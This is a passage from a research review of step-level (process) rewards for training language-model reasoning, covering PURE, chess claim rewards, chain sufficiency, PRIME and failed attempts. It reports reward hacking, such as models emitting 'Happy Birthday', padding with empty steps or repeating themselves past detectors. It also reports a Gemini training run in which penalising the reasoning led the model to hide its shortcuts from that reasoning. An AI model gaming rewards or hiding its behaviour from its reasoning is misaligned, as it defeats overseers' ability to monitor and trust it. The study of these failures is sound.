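where $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this sum as the main reason that process reward models (PRMs) had worked poorly in RL. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its credit, and the steps after it get zero.

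If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can raise it by adding empty steps. In the fifth section's example, the steps of the first Shelley chain scored 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.85, with the false date scoring 0.30. If the model added three empty sentences, such as "Let us consider the question carefully", and the PRM gave each one 0.95, the sum would rise from 3.00 to 5.85 even though the date would still be false.

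| Chain | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| False date | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| False date plus three empty sentences | 5.85 | 0.30 |
| Four sound steps at 0.95 each | 3.80 | 0.95 |

With a sum, padding lifts the false chain above the sound one. With a minimum, it changes nothing.

Cheng and colleagues show the same effect in a solution from a real training run, which has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Their PRM gave positive scores to sound steps and negative scores to wrong ones. Summing these scores credited the first planning step with +2.54 and the first wrong calculation with −1.07, so training would encourage planning and discourage calculating. PURE gave every step negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

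In the experiments, the step rewards came from a PRM trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled mathematics data. Training with the sum of the step rewards collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, below the 39.5% it had scored before RL. The next table shows the averages when training used the minimum instead of the sum. In the last column, the model also received answer rewards on a tenth of the problems.

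| Starting model | Before RL | Answer rewards | Step rewards | Step rewards and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step rewards alone did about as well as answer rewards, and on one of the tests they reached the same accuracy with only about 30% as many training updates. Combining the two did best, but almost all of the gain behind the 53.3% came from one small competition, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60% for answer rewards. On the other four tests, the combination beat answer rewards by only 0.6 points for that model, but by more than 3 points for each of the other two models.

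Using the minimum only delayed reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task. In every run with step rewards alone, the model eventually learned to write something like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it didn't penalize a polite opening that nothing followed. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, this happened at update 270. The table doesn't show these failures because it reports the best version saved during each run.

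Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiments. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting those solutions as wrong helped little, because the model began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed. The PRM also missed this repetition because its training data contained nothing similar.

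### What answer rewards do to the steps

If step rewards are this fragile, a developer might prefer to reward only answers and hope the steps improve too. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in chess, where a strong engine can check claims about a position.

Two 8-billion-parameter models were first fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis considers three candidate moves and states, for example, whether a move captures a piece, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. The models then trained on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. One version was rewarded only for the quality of its move. The other was also rewarded for the accuracy of its claims, which a program extracted and compared with a chess engine's output.

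| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in winning chances | Move agrees with own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before RL | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen, move reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen, move and claim rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| Llama, before RL | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Llama, move reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Llama, move and claim rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

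Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis much worse. In 69% of positions, the Llama model chose a different move from the one it had rated highest in its analysis. The Qwen model often analysed the same move twice, so it compared 1.65 different moves per position instead of 2.20.

Rewarding the claims repaired the models' analysis but hardly changed how often they found the best move. Some of the improvement in analysis is expected, because the rewards and the evaluation use the same kinds of comparison with the engine. In a more independent check, three LLM judges gave Qwen's reasoning 3.4 out of 5 with claim rewards and 2.6 with move rewards alone, at equal accuracy. But the model with only move rewards had not been fine-tuned on well-organised analyses, so some of the difference may reflect presentation.

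A small model trained on school mathematics showed a similar pattern. Answer rewards raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the conclusion of the model's own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With both answer and step rewards, accuracy was 76.3% and that share was 88.9%. According to the paper's abstract, answer rewards also made the arithmetic in the steps worse, but in the detailed results it improved slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8% correct. With step rewards, 90.5% of the arithmetic was correct.

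Kim and colleagues also had to stop the model from collecting most of its reward from easy claims. Noticing a capture is much easier than estimating the chance of winning. They therefore track the average score $\mu_k$ for each kind of claim $k$ and set its weight in proportion to

$$e^{(1-\mu_k)/T},$$

where a smaller $T$ concentrates the weight on weak areas. If the model scores 0.95 on captures and 0.40 on winning chances, and $T$ is 0.5, the weights are 25% and 75%. A reward for prose would need something similar, because a model can easily write true sentences that restate the question.

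### Can a reader get the answer from the chain?

A chess engine can check claims about chess, but most reasoning has no such checker. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) therefore measures two properties that can be assessed without labels for individual steps.

The first is causal importance, which is how much the model's own answer depends on the chain. The researchers cut the chain off after $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. For a chain of $T$ tokens,

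$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If the model is already 95% sure of "no" before it writes anything about Mary Shelley, and stays that sure, the score is close to 0.

The second property, sufficiency, is whether another reader can get the answer from the chain alone. A program deletes the stated answer, and GPT-4o-mini tries to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

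Sufficiency doesn't measure whether a chain is true. The first Shelley chain would probably score 1, because a reader who sees 1822 and 1889 will conclude that she wasn't alive, even without the question. The second chain might pass as well, since its last sentence states the conclusion. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is lenient. A high score is only weak evidence that a chain is good, though a low score is strong evidence that it is vague.

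Training Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles, algorithms and mathematics, reduced causal importance on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Answer rewards therefore didn't always make the chains worse, but both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix puzzle, the model became more accurate, but its chains shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results.

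The model may not need the chain on such tasks. Yu and colleagues trained further copies to answer without reasoning first. On tasks where both measures ended up low, the copies that wrote chains were on average 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. Where at least one measure was high, writing a chain raised accuracy by 18 points. Many multiple-choice questions in law or medicine may be like the tasks where both measures were low, because a model can often recognise the right option without working through the argument. Rewarding correct answers would then do little to keep the written argument sound.

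The researchers found two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model before RL on chains written by a stronger model. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 examples brought sufficiency after RL to about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them. The second was to add either the sufficiency or the causal-importance score to the answer reward, which generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

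A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, so that the reader no longer needs to be shown the question separately. To test for this, Yu and colleagues deleted any paraphrase of the question before scoring. The improvement remained, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question.

### Rewarding an answer only if the derivation holds

Both projects used step rewards to improve reasoning while keeping accuracy roughly constant. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that such rewards can also improve the answers. The paper starts from a problem in university science and engineering, where models can reach a right answer through a flawed derivation. Experts who checked model responses to 2,500 questions found this in about 17% of them. In one illustration, a model asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 uses the formula for the circumference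 and gets 4π, which is also the area.

They trained two base models by RL with the reward

$$R = \mathbb{I}(\text{answer is right}) \times \mathbb{I}(\text{derivation is sound}),$$

where each term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged both conditions. In the comparison runs it judged only the answer.

| Test | 8B model, answer | 8B model, answer and derivation | 14B model, answer | 14B model, answer and derivation |
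|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 21.0% | 29.6% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 37.2% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 50.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 fields, including law) | 64.9% | 66.1% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 26.9% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Average of all seven tests | 37.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 47.1% |

The gains are large in mathematics and science but small on MMLU-Pro, and the larger model lost almost 10 points on SuperGPQA. Wang and colleagues call the improvements consistent and don't discuss that drop. The larger model's SuperGPQA score ranged from 28% to 41% across six verifiers, and the most accurate verifier produced one of the lowest scores. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are the tests closest to general question answering, so there is little reason to expect the mathematics gains to carry over to law or history.

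The study also didn't test whether the trained models' derivations were sounder. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, missed many flaws but evidently still helped. When the benchmark's solutions had right answers but flawed derivations, it was correct only 46% of the time, the best result among the eight verifiers tested on them. This figure probably understates its ability in training, because the benchmark contains only solutions on which it had given inconsistent verdicts.

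Across five verifiers, those that were more accurate on the benchmark produced better models, and accuracy explained more than 90% of the variation in the models' performance. But five is a small sample, and verifiers that judge derivations well also tend to judge answers well, so the gains may not come from checking steps alone.

Two studies from earlier sections come closer to professional prose, but their results with LLM judges differ. In the risk-of-bias assessments, rule-based step rewards helped, but using an LLM judge's scores as rewards worked less well than rewarding the answer alone. SWiRL improved multi-hop question answering using only a judge's step scores. One possible reason for the difference is that SWiRL's judge could read the search results. SWiRL also trains the model on one new step at a time, so the model can't raise its score by adding more steps.

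### Where step rewards failed

As Cheng and colleagues note, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts in 2025, for three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is right, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a trained PRM invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the process. The developers still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale RL.

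PURE partly addresses the concern about reward hacking, at least in mathematics. The other two objections are stronger for prose than for mathematics, because a fluent sentence can contain several claims and experts disagree about labels.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) describe a failure in more detail in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They wrote long deduction problems in ordinary sentences. Some compare the prices of dishes (for example, two burritos cost 12 dollars less than two crab cakes) and ask for the price of another dish. Others list if-then rules about students and ask whether a conclusion follows. In half of the problems, they broke the chain of deductions, so the model should answer "Unknown" or "No".

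RL with answer rewards failed on the price problems. All three models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the problems. One cause, as in the Shelley example above, is that when every chain in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Liu and colleagues tried many versions of step rewards, and none gave the models a useful learning signal on either kind of problem. Step rewards ought to help here, because they can separate a chain that fails at the tenth step from one that fails at the first. The researchers divided chains by sentence, line or explicit marker, and scored steps with an LLM judge, with rules that matched intermediate values to the correct ones, or with a measure of the model's uncertainty. They also combined the step and answer rewards in different ways. The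 rewards that seemed plausible for prices didn't suit the if-then rules.

Adding a correct chain to each group, so that it always contains one success to learn from, worked much better. On the price problems, accuracy rose from 50% to 99% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and to 66% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The method requires a full correct solution for every training problem, which a program can supply for these puzzles but hardly ever for a legal question.

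Liu and colleagues give no figures for the failed attempts, so it isn't clear how close any came to working. A likely reason the chess study turned out differently is that its models started out stronger. They already found the best move in a fifth of positions and wrote analyses in the right format, whereas the untrained models were right less than 1% of the time on the price problems that had an answer. Yu and colleagues likewise found that their extra rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero. Step rewards seem to work only when the model already gets some of the reasoning right.

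### Learning to write what the checker likes

"Happy Birthday" is an obvious failure, but in prose a model could adapt in ways that are much harder to see. Suppose a checker compares dates with a biography and penalises "She died in 1822". The model might learn the correct date, or it might learn to write "She died long before the tower opened", which is true, supports the answer and contains no date for the checker to compare. The vaguer sentence would raise the model's score even if it still had the wrong date.

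Google saw reasoning become less open in this way during training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

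- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the number fall from about 89 to about 80 and thought the problem was getting better.

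In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it caused more shortcuts, because the quoted passage doesn't give the number of shortcuts in the comparison run. The run was also small and not part of any released model.

Google penalised signs of misbehaviour, while a step verifier penalises false or unsupported claims, so Google's figures don't apply directly to step verifiers. But both penalties push the model to change what it writes without controlling the computation behind it. Dragan and Popa use the incident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who relies on reasoning chains to notice misbehaviour has a strong reason to follow that policy. Someone who mainly wants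 a sound legal argument could instead have the model write a separate explanation for the reader and reward the steps in that explanation.

### Filtering once or rewarding continuously

Filtering has this problem too, because it also selects for whatever the checker scores highly. If a judge scores confident, textbook-style prose higher, the filtered data will contain more of it, and the model will learn to imitate it. Filtering and rewards differ in how far this selection can go.

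A simple calculation shows the effect of repetition. Suppose a model writes six sound chains for every chain with a flaw that the checker tends to miss. The checker passes 90% of the sound chains and 99% of the flawed ones, perhaps because the flawed ones are vaguer and contain less to object to. If the model learns to write each kind in proportion to how many pass, the share of flawed chains after $n$ rounds is

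$$\frac{1}{1 + 6\,(0.90/0.99)^n}.$$

| Rounds of selection | Flawed chains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 30 | 74% |

A small bias in the filtering has little effect in one round, but it comes to dominate when training repeats the filtering many times. Real RL doesn't follow this formula exactly. Rewards for correct answers would also slow the drift if the flaw sometimes led to a wrong answer, but a flaw like the false date in the Shelley chain usually doesn't.

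A filter can also only select from chains that already exist. A competent teacher model would not answer a mathematics problem with "Happy Birthday", so a PRM used as a filter would never score that answer. In RL, the model can produce such text by chance, get a high reward and then write it more often. However, RL can correct mistakes that the model makes now, while a filtered dataset reflects the mistakes of whichever model wrote it. Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining the PRM as the model changes, which would help it detect new exploits but would also require new labels.

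Continuous checking also takes more computation than filtering a dataset once. In PURE's runs on the two mathematics models, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems per update, which makes 256,000 chains to score over 500 updates. A trained PRM can score them quickly. SelfCheck would need about 10 million calls for chains of ten steps, compared with about 800,000 to filter the medical training set once.

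Developers also need a way to notice when step scores stop tracking the quality of the work. Cheng and colleagues could see that their models had begun exploiting the step scores because the researchers recorded how many answers were right, even in runs that didn't reward right answers. The step scores rose while the number of right answers dropped sharply. Legal memos and treatment plans have no answer key, so experts would have to read samples throughout training to get the same warning.
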